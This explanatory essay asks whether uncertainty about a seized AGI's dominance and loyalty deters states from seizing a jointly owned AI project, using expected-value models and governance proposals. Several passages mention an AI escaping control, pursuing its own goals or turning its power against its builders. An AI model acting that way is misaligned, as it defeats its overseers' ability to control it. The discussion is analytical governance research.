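# Whether doubt about a seized AI's power and loyalty deters its seizure

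## What is a shared AI system, and why might doubt protect it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as the most capable people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. Forecasts of when either will arrive vary widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here. Because such a system might give whoever controls it a great deal of power, some researchers have proposed that several governments build and own it together.

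A shared AI system is an advanced AI that several states or institutions own and govern jointly under an agreed charter. These members own the data centres, which are full of chips, and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored as a very large file. Joint ownership is vulnerable because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A seizure occurs when one member, or a faction inside the project, takes exclusive control against the rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single large project, lists both internal power grabs and stolen weights among the emergencies to plan for.

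Locks and threats are the familiar ways to prevent seizure. Doubt may also offer protection, and nobody has to create it. A would-be seizer cannot be sure that the system is strong enough to put the seizer above all its rivals, or that the AI would obey it afterwards.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out an unusually concrete design for a shared system, "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. He took the name and much of the structure from Intelsat, the body through which the United States and its allies built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 gave the US 60.1% of the votes at first, but the most important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other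 members (Hadshar 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*).

MacAskill's version has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which he includes because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on them. Votes are based on equity. The US gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and countries that keep to the project's rules get 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale, though companies that buy in get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what values and loyalties to train into it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty suggests that the AI should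 not be loyal to any single country or person, which matters a good deal to anyone hoping to seize it.

Members also agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, though the draft treaty lets the project license exceptions. A member may train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research.

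Half of the project's computing power would be in the US, and MacAskill acknowledges the risk that the US takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. He proposes two safeguards. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. Existing cryptographic methods can do this, such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a key so that any large enough group of holders can rebuild it and a smaller group learns nothing about it.

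The US may well reject these terms. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says that the US plausibly would not accept shared kill switches, and he offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as part of a line of research that the organisation does not currently plan to continue. The plan is therefore useful mainly as an example with numbers.

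Those shares may also change. When Intelsat's members replaced the interim agreements in 1973, they capped the US vote at 40%. MacAskill's treaty is interim too, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. A member considering seizure has to compare it with the share it expects to keep, which could be smaller than its current share.

### Inability, punishment and doubt

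If the US government considered taking the system, it might find that it could not, because the other founders held the missing parts of the key or had already shut the machines down. The split weights and kill switches are meant to create this inability, and they may also affect how uncertain the seizer is.

A would-be seizer might also be able to take the system but hold back for fear of what the others would do next. MacAskill lists threats that other countries could make to keep the US from building AGI alone, and most of them would work equally well against a seizure. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold processors and the machines that make them. Others could close their markets to American AI. The most extreme threats are cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes how leaders may turn to preventive action when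 they see a rival state approaching a "strategic monopoly" on power.

Deterrence by doubt is restraint that comes from uncertainty about one's own gain. Even if the US were certain that it could take the system and that nobody would respond, it might still hesitate, because the system might turn out to be weaker than it had hoped or might not follow its instructions.

Doubt and the threat of punishment partly overlap. A country with complete dominance would have little to fear from retaliation, so a seizer unsure whether it would dominate is partly unsure whether the others could still hurt it. The two are still worth distinguishing because rivals can strengthen the threat of punishment by arming themselves or making their threats more credible, while doubt depends on what the seizer believes about the AI.

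The seizer's beliefs concern two things. One is dominance, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, write that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. They call this speculative, and also take seriously a much less dramatic possibility, that progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

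The other is loyalty, the AI's continued obedience to whoever seized it. Loyalty could fail because the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims none of its overseers intended. It could also fail because the AI works as designed, since an AI trained to serve the whole project, and no single country, might refuse to work for a member that had just broken the charter.

### The argument and the suspected paradox

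Put together, the case for deterrence by doubt has four steps:

1. The seizer cannot be sure that the system would give it dominance.
2. It cannot be sure that the AI would stay loyal.
3. If the seizure fails, it loses the good share that it already had.
4. So a prudent member goes on sharing.

Researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would bring dominance. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that AIs only a little less capable than the leader might be able to resist it. Rendall and colleagues report a similar disagreement among scholars of international relations. Some fear that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do so.

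*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a reason to doubt an AI's loyalty. It says that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a plan to use them for decisive advantage may be flawed from the start. Bostrom observed in 2014 that the power of a superintelligence lies first of all in the system itself, which might turn that power against the project that built it.

The better the seizer's present position, the more it stands to lose. In MacAskill's plan, the US already has a majority of the votes and day-to-day control, so it would risk a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies this intuition to a simpler imagined case, in which the US and China agree in advance to share whatever superintelligence brings. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources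 to a 20% chance of all of it. The two are equal in expected resources, but the guarantee is worth more because the first fifth of the world matters more to a state than the last fifth.

The fourth step follows from the other three only if the doubt is large enough, since every seizure in history has involved some risk and many people have gone ahead anyway. Doubt deters a seizer only if it lowers their estimated probability of success below the threshold above which seizing is worth more to them than continuing to share. The seizer needs the AI to be both dominant and obedient, which strengthens the argument, because an AI with only one of these qualities would be no use to them.

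If doubt protects the shared system, though, reliable information about what it can do might endanger it. Members of a joint project and the public will want that information for good reasons of safety and trust. But each convincing demonstration of the system's strength also gives a would-be seizer more reason to think it is worth taking. Rendall and colleagues treat the difficulty of measuring AI as a danger, because nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and two states might go to war each believing that it would win. Inside a shared project, the same difficulty could be deterring seizure.

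MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to this worry. Their bargain works only while nobody knows who will win. Once superintelligence exists, they write, the winner no longer has an incentive to share. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that if superintelligence really is a decisive advantage, whoever gets it first has a strong reason to use it at once. Both claims assume that the winner knows it has won and that the AI will cooperate. Capability disclosure mainly affects the first assumption, and it could just as well reveal that the system is weaker than people had thought. So the paradox is only a suspicion so far.

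### Bostrom's reasons for restraint

The idea that doubt can deter a would-be hegemon goes back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 5 he asks whether a project that had gained a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He compares this to the US nuclear monopoly after 1945, which the Americans did not use to rule the world. He then lists several things that might dissuade a human organisation from forming a singleton.

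The first is that people's appetite for resources levels off. Their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much someone wants them, are often bounded. Bostrom's examples are a person who will not stake all her capital on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state that will not risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Both bets, like the 20% in MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain, are exactly even in expected resources. Even a mildly cautious actor would refuse them, so they are rather weak evidence about a seizer who thinks the odds are well in its favour.

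People also do not always try to maximise anything. They may settle for an outcome that is good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the result, or do what their office seems to demand. Bostrom thinks that confusion and uncertainty also tend to deter people from an act that is irreversible, breaks a norm and has no precedent. Revolutions that topple the old order, for example, often fail to deliver what their leaders promised.

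Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. Suppose that sixty members of a group of a hundred could take power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty might then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five might shut out the other fifteen. Since anyone in the original hundred could end up shut out, everyone has some reason to leave the rules alone. Finally, a takeover brings losses of life, money and moral standing, which would have been enormous in the nuclear case.

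Only some of these restraints involve doubt. Moral refusal and cost could restrain even a seizer who was certain of success. Strategic uncertainty is a form of doubt, and so is the conspirator's worry about whether he will be among the last twenty. Doubt deters a state because each extra unit of power is worth less to it than the one before. A state that valued every extra unit equally would accept much worse odds.

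The list also fits a shared AI project imperfectly. Bostrom assumes a project that already has the decisive advantage, which leaves no room for doubt about dominance. He also draws up the list largely to ask whether the same things would restrain a superintelligent AI acting for itself, and he suspects that many would not. Even among human powers, he concludes, a large enough technological lead makes a takeover easy and therefore more likely.

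Readers of the book raised parts of this idea but did little to develop them. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a post for an online reading group, guessed that the US would have declined a gamble with even odds of world hegemony and destruction. Twelve years later, a reader replying to MacAskill and Hadshar's essay argued that people in government should prefer to keep AI decentralised, because each of them would lose more by losing power than they would gain from sole power. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, attributes Cold War restraint to each superpower's fear of losing what it had. Each side largely feared the other's missiles, so this is deterrence by punishment, though it resembles the argument from doubt.

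No single work found so far develops the whole argument for a shared system. The closest is probably *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that a rational state should not race to build superintelligence. It grants the racers' premise that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, then shows how dangerous this would make the race: rivals might attack before the project is finished, the state might lose control of the AI, and even a controlled system could destroy democracy at home. Because the paper is about racing, nobody in it has a share in a joint project to lose. It also assumes that the winner's AI would bring dominance, which the argument from doubt questions.

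But they do connect the two doubts in a way that the scattered remarks elsewhere do not. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise other states could keep up or intervene. In theory, the risk of losing control is also highest when growth is extremely fast. If they are right, a seizer who became more confident of dominance would often have reason to become less confident of the AI's loyalty.

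## How much doubt makes a seizure a bad bet?

A member deciding whether to seize the shared system is choosing between the share it already has and a gamble for the whole. A short calculation can illustrate the terms of that gamble, though nobody knows the true numbers.

Suppose there is a chance d that the system would give the seizer dominance, and a chance L that the AI would stay loyal. Score a successful seizure as 1, a failed one as 0, and continued sharing as S, which lies somewhere in between. A seizure succeeds only if the system is strong enough and the AI obeys, so its chance of success is d × L. Because success scores 1 and failure 0, this is also what the gamble is worth on average. The member should seize only if

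d × L > S

which makes S the threshold. Take d = 0.7, L = 0.6 and S = 0.5. The gamble is worth 0.42, which falls short of 0.5, so the member goes on sharing even though it thinks that dominance and loyalty are each more likely than not.

The calculation assumes that the member can physically take the system. If kill switches and split weights reduced the member's chance of doing so to 80%, and it also lost its share if the attempt failed, the gamble would be worth 0.34.

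### Why the two doubts multiply

Two fairly small doubts can combine into a large one. A member that put both chances at 0.7 would still hold back, because their product is 0.49. In the running example, where L is 0.6, d would have to be above 0.83 for a seizure to be a good bet.

If L is below S, no amount of capability makes a seizure worthwhile. With L at 0.45, seizing even a system certain to give dominance would be worth only 0.45. Likewise, a perfectly obedient AI is not worth seizing if d is below S.

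Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, built what is probably the closest published model. In it, two powers have agreed to limit their AI development, and each must decide whether to cheat in secret. Cooperation is worth 1 and losing the race is worth 0. If U is the value of winning, p the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win, then cheating pays when

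U × (1 − p) × w > 1

Dividing both sides by U gives (1 − p) × w > 1/U. This has the same form as d × L > S, with 1/U as the threshold, although their p covers war and misuse as well as loss of control. In their example, U is at most 1.5 and p is at least 0.1. A power would then need at least a 74% chance of winning, or odds of about three to one, for cheating to look rational. They think quick detection of cheating would make such odds very unlikely.

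Their model also has a probability of catastrophe above which cheating is never worthwhile, however likely the cheater is to win. The appendix gives this threshold as 1/U, but the inequality it comes from gives 1 − 1/U. If U is 1.5, any chance of catastrophe above one third therefore deters every cheater, whereas the printed formula puts the threshold at two thirds.

### When capability and loyalty are linked

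Multiplying d by L is correct if dominance and loyalty are independent, or if L means the chance that a system strong enough to dominate is also loyal. Otherwise, the chance of getting both depends on how they are linked. With d at 0.7 and L at 0.6, that chance could be as low as 0.3, if every system too weak to dominate is loyal, or as high as 0.6, if every loyal system is strong enough to dominate. The threshold of 0.5 falls inside this range, so the same two estimates could support either decision.

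The lower end is more likely if Katzke and Futerman are right that decisive capability and loss of control tend to go together. Suppose that, starting from the running example, L falls by 0.05 for every 0.1 rise in d. The gamble's value then peaks at about 0.45, when d is 0.95, and never reaches 0.5. If L fell by 0.1 instead, a stronger system would be a worse target. With d at 0.9 and L at 0.4, the gamble would be worth only 0.36.

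However, a seizer with a big lead might be able to use some of it to make the AI more loyal. Aarne and Petrie make this objection to their own model. They call it unrealistic that a high enough risk of catastrophe should rule out cheating altogether, because a power sure of winning could give up part of its advantage to reduce the risk. For example, a seizer might spend months testing the AI while its rivals caught up a little. If this lowered d from 1 to 0.85 and raised L from 0.45 to 0.65, the gamble would go from 0.45 to 0.55, and the seizure would become a good bet. So the rule that capability cannot make up for disloyalty holds only if time and caution cannot increase loyalty much.

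### What a share is worth

The threshold depends on the member's current share and its attitude to risk. In MacAskill's plan the US holds 52% of the equity. If it valued every extra percentage point equally, S would be 0.52. If value followed the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the equity was worth half as much as all of it, S would be about 0.72. The other eight founders hold 15% together, or about 1.9% each if split evenly.

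| Member | Share | Threshold if value is linear | Threshold if value follows a square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Each of the other eight founders | about 1.9% | 0.019 | 0.14 |

If the gamble is worth 0.42, then in both cases the US would keep sharing and every other member would seize the AI. Doubt deters the small members least because they have little to lose.

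Small members are also the least able to seize anything. One that took only the data centres on its own soil would probably have a d far below 0.7. If L is still 0.6, seizure is a good bet for a small member that values shares linearly when d is above about 3%, and for one that values them by their square root when d is above about 23%. Few small states could expect a 23% chance of dominating the world, but a 3% chance is easier to imagine, particularly for a member that got hold of a full copy of the weights.

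Some members may also like risk. If value followed the square of the share, the US threshold would fall to 0.27 and the running example would favour a seizure. States rarely describe themselves as gamblers, but undervaluing what they have can have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Such officials have a very low S, since someone who regards anything short of sole control as defeat will see little value in a 52% share.

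Equity is only a rough stand-in for the value of sharing. It sets each member's share of the profits in Forethought's proposed project, but the US, with its majority, would have well over half of the day-to-day control. Beyond its 1.9% share, a small founder could buy frontier chips, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country like New Zealand might get most of what it wanted from superintelligence under this arrangement, which would put its true S much nearer to 1 than to 0.019.

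Aarne and Petrie's choice of U involves the same judgement. They write that if states valued territory and resources linearly, winning would be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as cooperating, depending on how much each state expected to get from cooperation. The threshold would then be between 0.5 and 0.1. If states mostly wanted to keep what they had, U and the threshold would both be close to 1. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, which gives a threshold of 0.67. They acknowledge that the result is quite sensitive to this number and that cheating becomes extremely tempting when U is 2 or more.

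The other members might be able to deter a tempted member by offering it a larger share. A failed seizure wastes a lot, so there should be room for a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions, rational states would all prefer some settlement to a risky and damaging fight. Aarne and Petrie likewise suggest that a country lagging in AI could offer the leader concessions to bring it into an agreement.

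The shares would have to be large, though. A member with a 42% chance of success who valued shares linearly would want 42% of the project. The project could give that much to two such members, but not to nine. If members instead valued a share by its square root, each would settle for about 18%, and the project could satisfy five. Larger shares are therefore a reasonable answer when only one or two members could plausibly carry out a seizure, as in MacAskill's plan, but a poor one when many could.

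### What failure costs

The running example scores a failed seizure as 0, but failure could be better or worse than that. Call its value f. The seizer then gets 1 with probability d × L and f the rest of the time, and should seize only if

d × L > (S − f) / (1 − f)

Punishment makes f negative. If the other members could impose a loss half as large as the prize, f would be −0.5, and the threshold in the running example would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If the loss were as large as the prize, the threshold would be 0.75.

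Punishment makes the most difference where doubt is the weakest deterrent. For a small founder that values shares linearly, a punishment as large as the prize raises the threshold from 0.019 to about 0.51, which is enough to stop a seizure worth 0.42. A loss of about 0.69 times the prize would also be enough. A member with little to lose inside the project may still have a lot to lose outside it, such as its trade, its allies or its safety.

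Doubt also strengthens the threat of punishment, because in this model only failed seizures are punished. A member with a 42% chance of success would think punishment more likely than not.

A failed seizure could also leave the seizer with something of value, which weakens the deterrent. Suppose the US took the data centres on its soil and the AI obeyed but didn't give it dominance. The US would still have half of the project's chips, unless the others had used the kill switches. If those chips were worth 0.2, the threshold would drop to 0.375, and a gamble worth 0.42 would become a good bet. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie's model scores defeat by a rival as no better than destruction by AI, but they concede that states would probably prefer to be conquered by other people, and that allowing for this makes cheating somewhat more tempting.

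### Dangers that cancel out

The main objection to the argument is that much of the doubt about loyalty may exist with or without a seizure. A misaligned AI may escape human control whoever is in charge. A member that stays in the project also faces this danger, so it is no reason to prefer sharing to seizing.

Let m be the chance that the AI escapes whether or not anyone seizes it, an outcome that scores 0 for everyone. Let k be the chance that an AI which does not escape in this way also obeys the seizer. The seizer's overall chance of a loyal AI is then L = (1 − m) × k. Sharing is also worth something only if the AI does not escape, so its value falls from S to (1 − m) × S. The member should seize if

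d × (1 − m) × k > (1 − m) × S

The factor (1 − m) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

d × k > S

Only disloyalty caused by the seizure itself, which is what k measures, can deter.

This can reverse the running example. Suppose L is still 0.6, but now because m is 0.25 and k is 0.8. Seizing is still worth 0.42, but sharing is now worth 0.375 instead of 0.5, so the member should seize. With the other numbers unchanged, seizing is the better choice whenever the common danger exceeds 16%.

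Making the catastrophe worse does not strengthen deterrence. If it scored −10 or −1,000 instead of 0, the same expected loss would be subtracted from both sides of the comparison, leaving the result unchanged. So a member could be terrified of misaligned AI and still not be deterred from seizing the AI.

The cancellation is complete only if a seizure doesn't change the danger. A seizer working in haste, without the other members' experts, might well make the AI more likely to escape. In the example with m at 0.25, a seizure would have to raise the danger to about 33% before the member held back. But a member that thought its partners careless might expect to handle the AI more safely than they would, and its fear of misalignment would then become a reason to seize.

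Aarne and Petrie largely avoid the problem by assuming that cooperation avoids the major risks, so the risk of catastrophe counts only against cheating. That assumption is reasonable for an agreement to restrain AI development, but less so for a joint project, whose members are building the dangerous system together.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found the same cancellation in a model of two rivals racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AI is aligned and yields a prize V, which goes entirely to the first mover in the simplest version. Otherwise both sides suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The leader's expected payoff is

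πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

−(1 − π)D

A player deploys first if leading beats following. The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions and cancels out, so the player deploys whenever V is greater than I/π. Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 1,000. Each player will rush to deploy an AI worth more than 12.5, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, because a larger catastrophe raises the second value but not the first.

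In Tan's model, a loss that falls only on the first mover restores deterrence. He imagines a regulator that requires anyone deploying an AI to put up a large sum in advance, which they lose if the AI has no independent safety certificate. In the example, a private loss of 100 if the AI is misaligned would raise the first figure from 12.5 to 37.5. A private loss equal to D would raise it to 262.5 and close the gap. Tan would set the loss at twice D, so that the first mover also takes account of its rival's loss, but he admits that nobody could put up such a sum when D represents global ruin. An AI that refused to work for anyone who broke the charter would impose a private loss of this kind, since a member that kept to the rules would never face it.

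Tan's players, however, have no peaceful option, because if one waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AI. A member of a shared project can keep sharing, and if the project is more careful than a lone seizer would be, the extra danger of seizing counts against it. Tan also finds that neither side rushes to be first if they split the prize equally, because coming second is then no worse than winning. A joint project tries to do much the same, but its members must believe that the split would hold even if one of them gained the upper hand.

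### RAND's model of the race to AGI

A model from RAND, an American public policy research organisation, shows when a shared danger deters and when it does not affect the choice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) imagines two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophic risks such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons or war between great powers.

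If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − x) × (A − B), at a cost of c. Accelerating is worthwhile only if the improvement is larger than c. With numbers chosen here for illustration (A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25), the improvement is 2.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
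| One accelerates alone | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, each country should do what it expects the other to do. If the other holds back, holding back yields 6 rather than 5, and if the other accelerates, accelerating yields 3 rather than 1. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a race are both stable and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other.

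Once the rival accelerates, c no longer matters. Accelerating is then better by 2 in both columns, because both countries incur c either way. So the model contains Tan's cancellation, but only in the half of the table where the rival accelerates. Tan attributes the difference to timing. RAND's countries choose before the race begins, while his are already in it and take the rival's acceleration as given. A member of a shared project whose members still trust one another is more like RAND's countries, so it has to count any danger that its own seizure would add. If it expected somebody else to seize the system, that danger would largely cancel.

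Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. In the simpler version, where each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable if

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < R

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and R is how much more a country earns each round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. Take the column where c is 1, which was a prisoner's dilemma in the single game. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint needs an R of only about 0.11. If the chance is 50%, it needs an R of 1. Ordinary returns can therefore keep countries patient while AGI seems far away, but they count for less as it gets closer. A shared project might face the same problem if its members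 were content with yearly profits until the final prize came into view.

The RAND model does not directly test whether doubt deters seizure. Its two countries are rivals and own nothing jointly. Its A is already an average over uncertain outcomes, so the model does not represent doubt about dominance separately. The harm from uncontrolled AI always falls on both countries, so the model has no AI that disobeys only the country that broke the rules. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks alike, and that the size of the danger does not depend on the size of the prize. They list all of these as assumptions that later work could relax. The last matters most here because Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger and the prize grow together.

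Still, doubt about dominance can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If doubt cut the average value of being first from 10 to 5, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 2 to 0.75, which is less than a c of 1.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, examines this kind of doubt more directly. In its model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make development as safe as possible. The states are unsure whether superintelligence can be built and which of them is better placed to build it. When they have little doubt, the leading state tends to trust its lead and the lagging one becomes desperate. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be sure it would win a race.

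In another range, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and does not fear a catastrophe enough to pass it up. The small founders with their 1.9% are in a similar position, except that they would have to overtake a project that was still running.

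## Would a seized system give its holder dominance?

In the running example, the seizer put its chance of dominance, d, at 0.7. Whether that estimate is reasonable depends first on what the seizer would get.

### What a seizer would hold

Under Forethought's plan, a US government that seized the data centres on its soil before anyone used the kill switches would have about half the chips. It would probably keep many of the staff as well, because the project hires one or more companies to develop the AI, and the plan's examples (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American or American-owned.

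The weights are harder to get. Six of the nine founders must agree to decrypt them, so the US would need to find a readable copy some other way. Even then, if an encrypted copy existed outside the US, the remaining eight founders would be enough to decrypt it and could run the same AI in the other half of the data centres. To have the system to itself, the US would have to destroy their copies or stop at least three of the eight from contributing their parts.

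After a seizure, the other founders could take away much of what the US had joined for. Forethought's reasons for the US to join include shared costs, foreign talent and priority access to advanced chips. The other founders could forbid their citizens to work on American AI. They could withhold processors and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips, or sell them to China instead. They could also start a rival programme, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI".

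Losing access to new chips would hurt the US more over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the US started with as much computing power as its former partners, then got no new chips for a year while they kept up that rate, it would end the year with less than a third as much as they had. A complete cut-off is unlikely, though. Taiwan, which is central to the production of AI chips, is not a founder in Forethought's plan and might keep selling to the US, although its factories rely on Dutch machines.

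### Why a monopoly enlarges the prize

Someone who seized a shared project of this kind would also face less competition than someone who seized an ordinary AI company. The project's members have agreed to stop training frontier models elsewhere, and other countries must do the same to share in the benefits. The project also pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to be well ahead of any competitor.

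Forethought wants this monopoly for safety, because a developer with no close rival can slow down at a dangerous moment, or stop for a few months, without anyone overtaking it. But a seizer who locked the others out would have the same lead. The seizer's former partners would have to start again from whatever they had last trained, which might be years out of date, and they would have no AI researchers of their own to help.

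MacAskill and Hadshar think that a consortium of governments is more likely than a single country to become a de facto world government. It would have more military and economic power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. Whoever seized the system would inherit only part of this advantage, because they would turn their partners into adversaries and might lose the supply chain with them. The monopoly also binds only those who agreed to it. If China had stayed outside and continued training, the seizer's dominance might well depend on their lead over China, since dominance means a lead over all rivals.

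### The case for dominance

The usual argument for dominance begins with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, each advance leading to the next. MacAskill and Hadshar say the power this would give the leading project depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. They think nobody can currently rule out an explosion that is very fast, very long and very concentrated. Such an explosion would effectively give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly checked it.

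A seizure affects the project's independence from suppliers more than it affects the other two. If rapid progress needs a steady flow of new chips, a seizer at odds with the chip-making countries is at a serious disadvantage. If better software is enough, the seizer may not need new chips for a while.

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of dominance that the holder might gain from its lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most respects, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. This dominance might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or from much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also remove the nuclear threat, for instance by locating submarines, shooting down missiles, or deceiving an enemy so thoroughly that it could not tell what was happening.

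Any single item on this list may prove impossible, but the case for dominance doesn't depend on any one of them. A superintelligence would speed up all later military invention, including the invention of weapons nobody has thought of yet. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

The value of the seizer's gamble depends on which of the two levels a success would reach, but the calculation so far has counted every success as 1. Suppose the 0.7 in the running example consists of a 0.3 chance of a strategic monopoly and a 0.4 chance of subnuclear dominance, and that the seizer values subnuclear dominance at 0.6. With the chance of loyalty still at 0.6, the gamble is worth about 0.32 instead of 0.42.

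Dominance is easier to reach under the definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post by pimpale. By that definition, an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so. The holder could meet this standard without conquering anyone, by keeping its rivals where they are while its own lead grows. But it would still have to stop nuclear-armed states from doing something they regard as vital to their survival.

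### How large a lead would it need?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that dominance may depend on how far one side's AI is ahead of its competitors'. They question the common assumption, behind much of this discussion, that an AI with enough capability gives its holder dominance over anyone with a weaker one. If one side's AI is at level 30 and the other's is at level 15, the first side may well dominate. If the other's is at level 29, the first side may not, even though both systems would overwhelm a country with today's AI.

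So the seizer needs to know how far behind its rivals are and how quickly the gap would grow. Suppose they trail by four months, meaning that they need four months at the usual pace of research to reach the holder's current position. If nobody speeds up, the holder makes four months of progress in that time and the gap stays the same. If the holder alone can use its AI to do research ten times as fast, it makes 40 months of progress, measured at the old pace, before its rivals reach its starting point. Its lead is then the original lag multiplied by the ratio of the two speeds.

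| What happens | When rivals reach the holder's starting point | Holder's lead by then, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | After 4 months | 4 |
| The holder alone speeds up tenfold | After 4 months | 40 |
| The holder speeds up tenfold and rivals threefold | After 1.3 months | 13 |
| The holder loses 3 months to disruption, then speeds up tenfold | After 4 months | 10 |

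The last row is especially relevant to a seizer, because moving a model to new machines, replacing foreign staff and repairing sabotage could easily take three months. In this example, that delay would eliminate three quarters of the seizer's lead, and a four-month delay would eliminate all of it.

Once the rivals reach the holder's starting point, they may be able to speed up tenfold as well. They then stay four months behind, but four months now brings as much progress as 40 months did at the old pace. The rivals close the gap only if the holder's progress slows before theirs does, perhaps because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

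Rivals could make up for a lag in algorithms by using more chips, but a longer lag would require far more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so training an equally capable model takes a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. At that rate, rivals four months behind in algorithms could catch up with about 1.4 times as much computing power, while rivals 40 months behind would need about 39 times as much. Former partners who kept the supply chain might manage a 1.4-fold increase but would be very unlikely to manage a 39-fold one.

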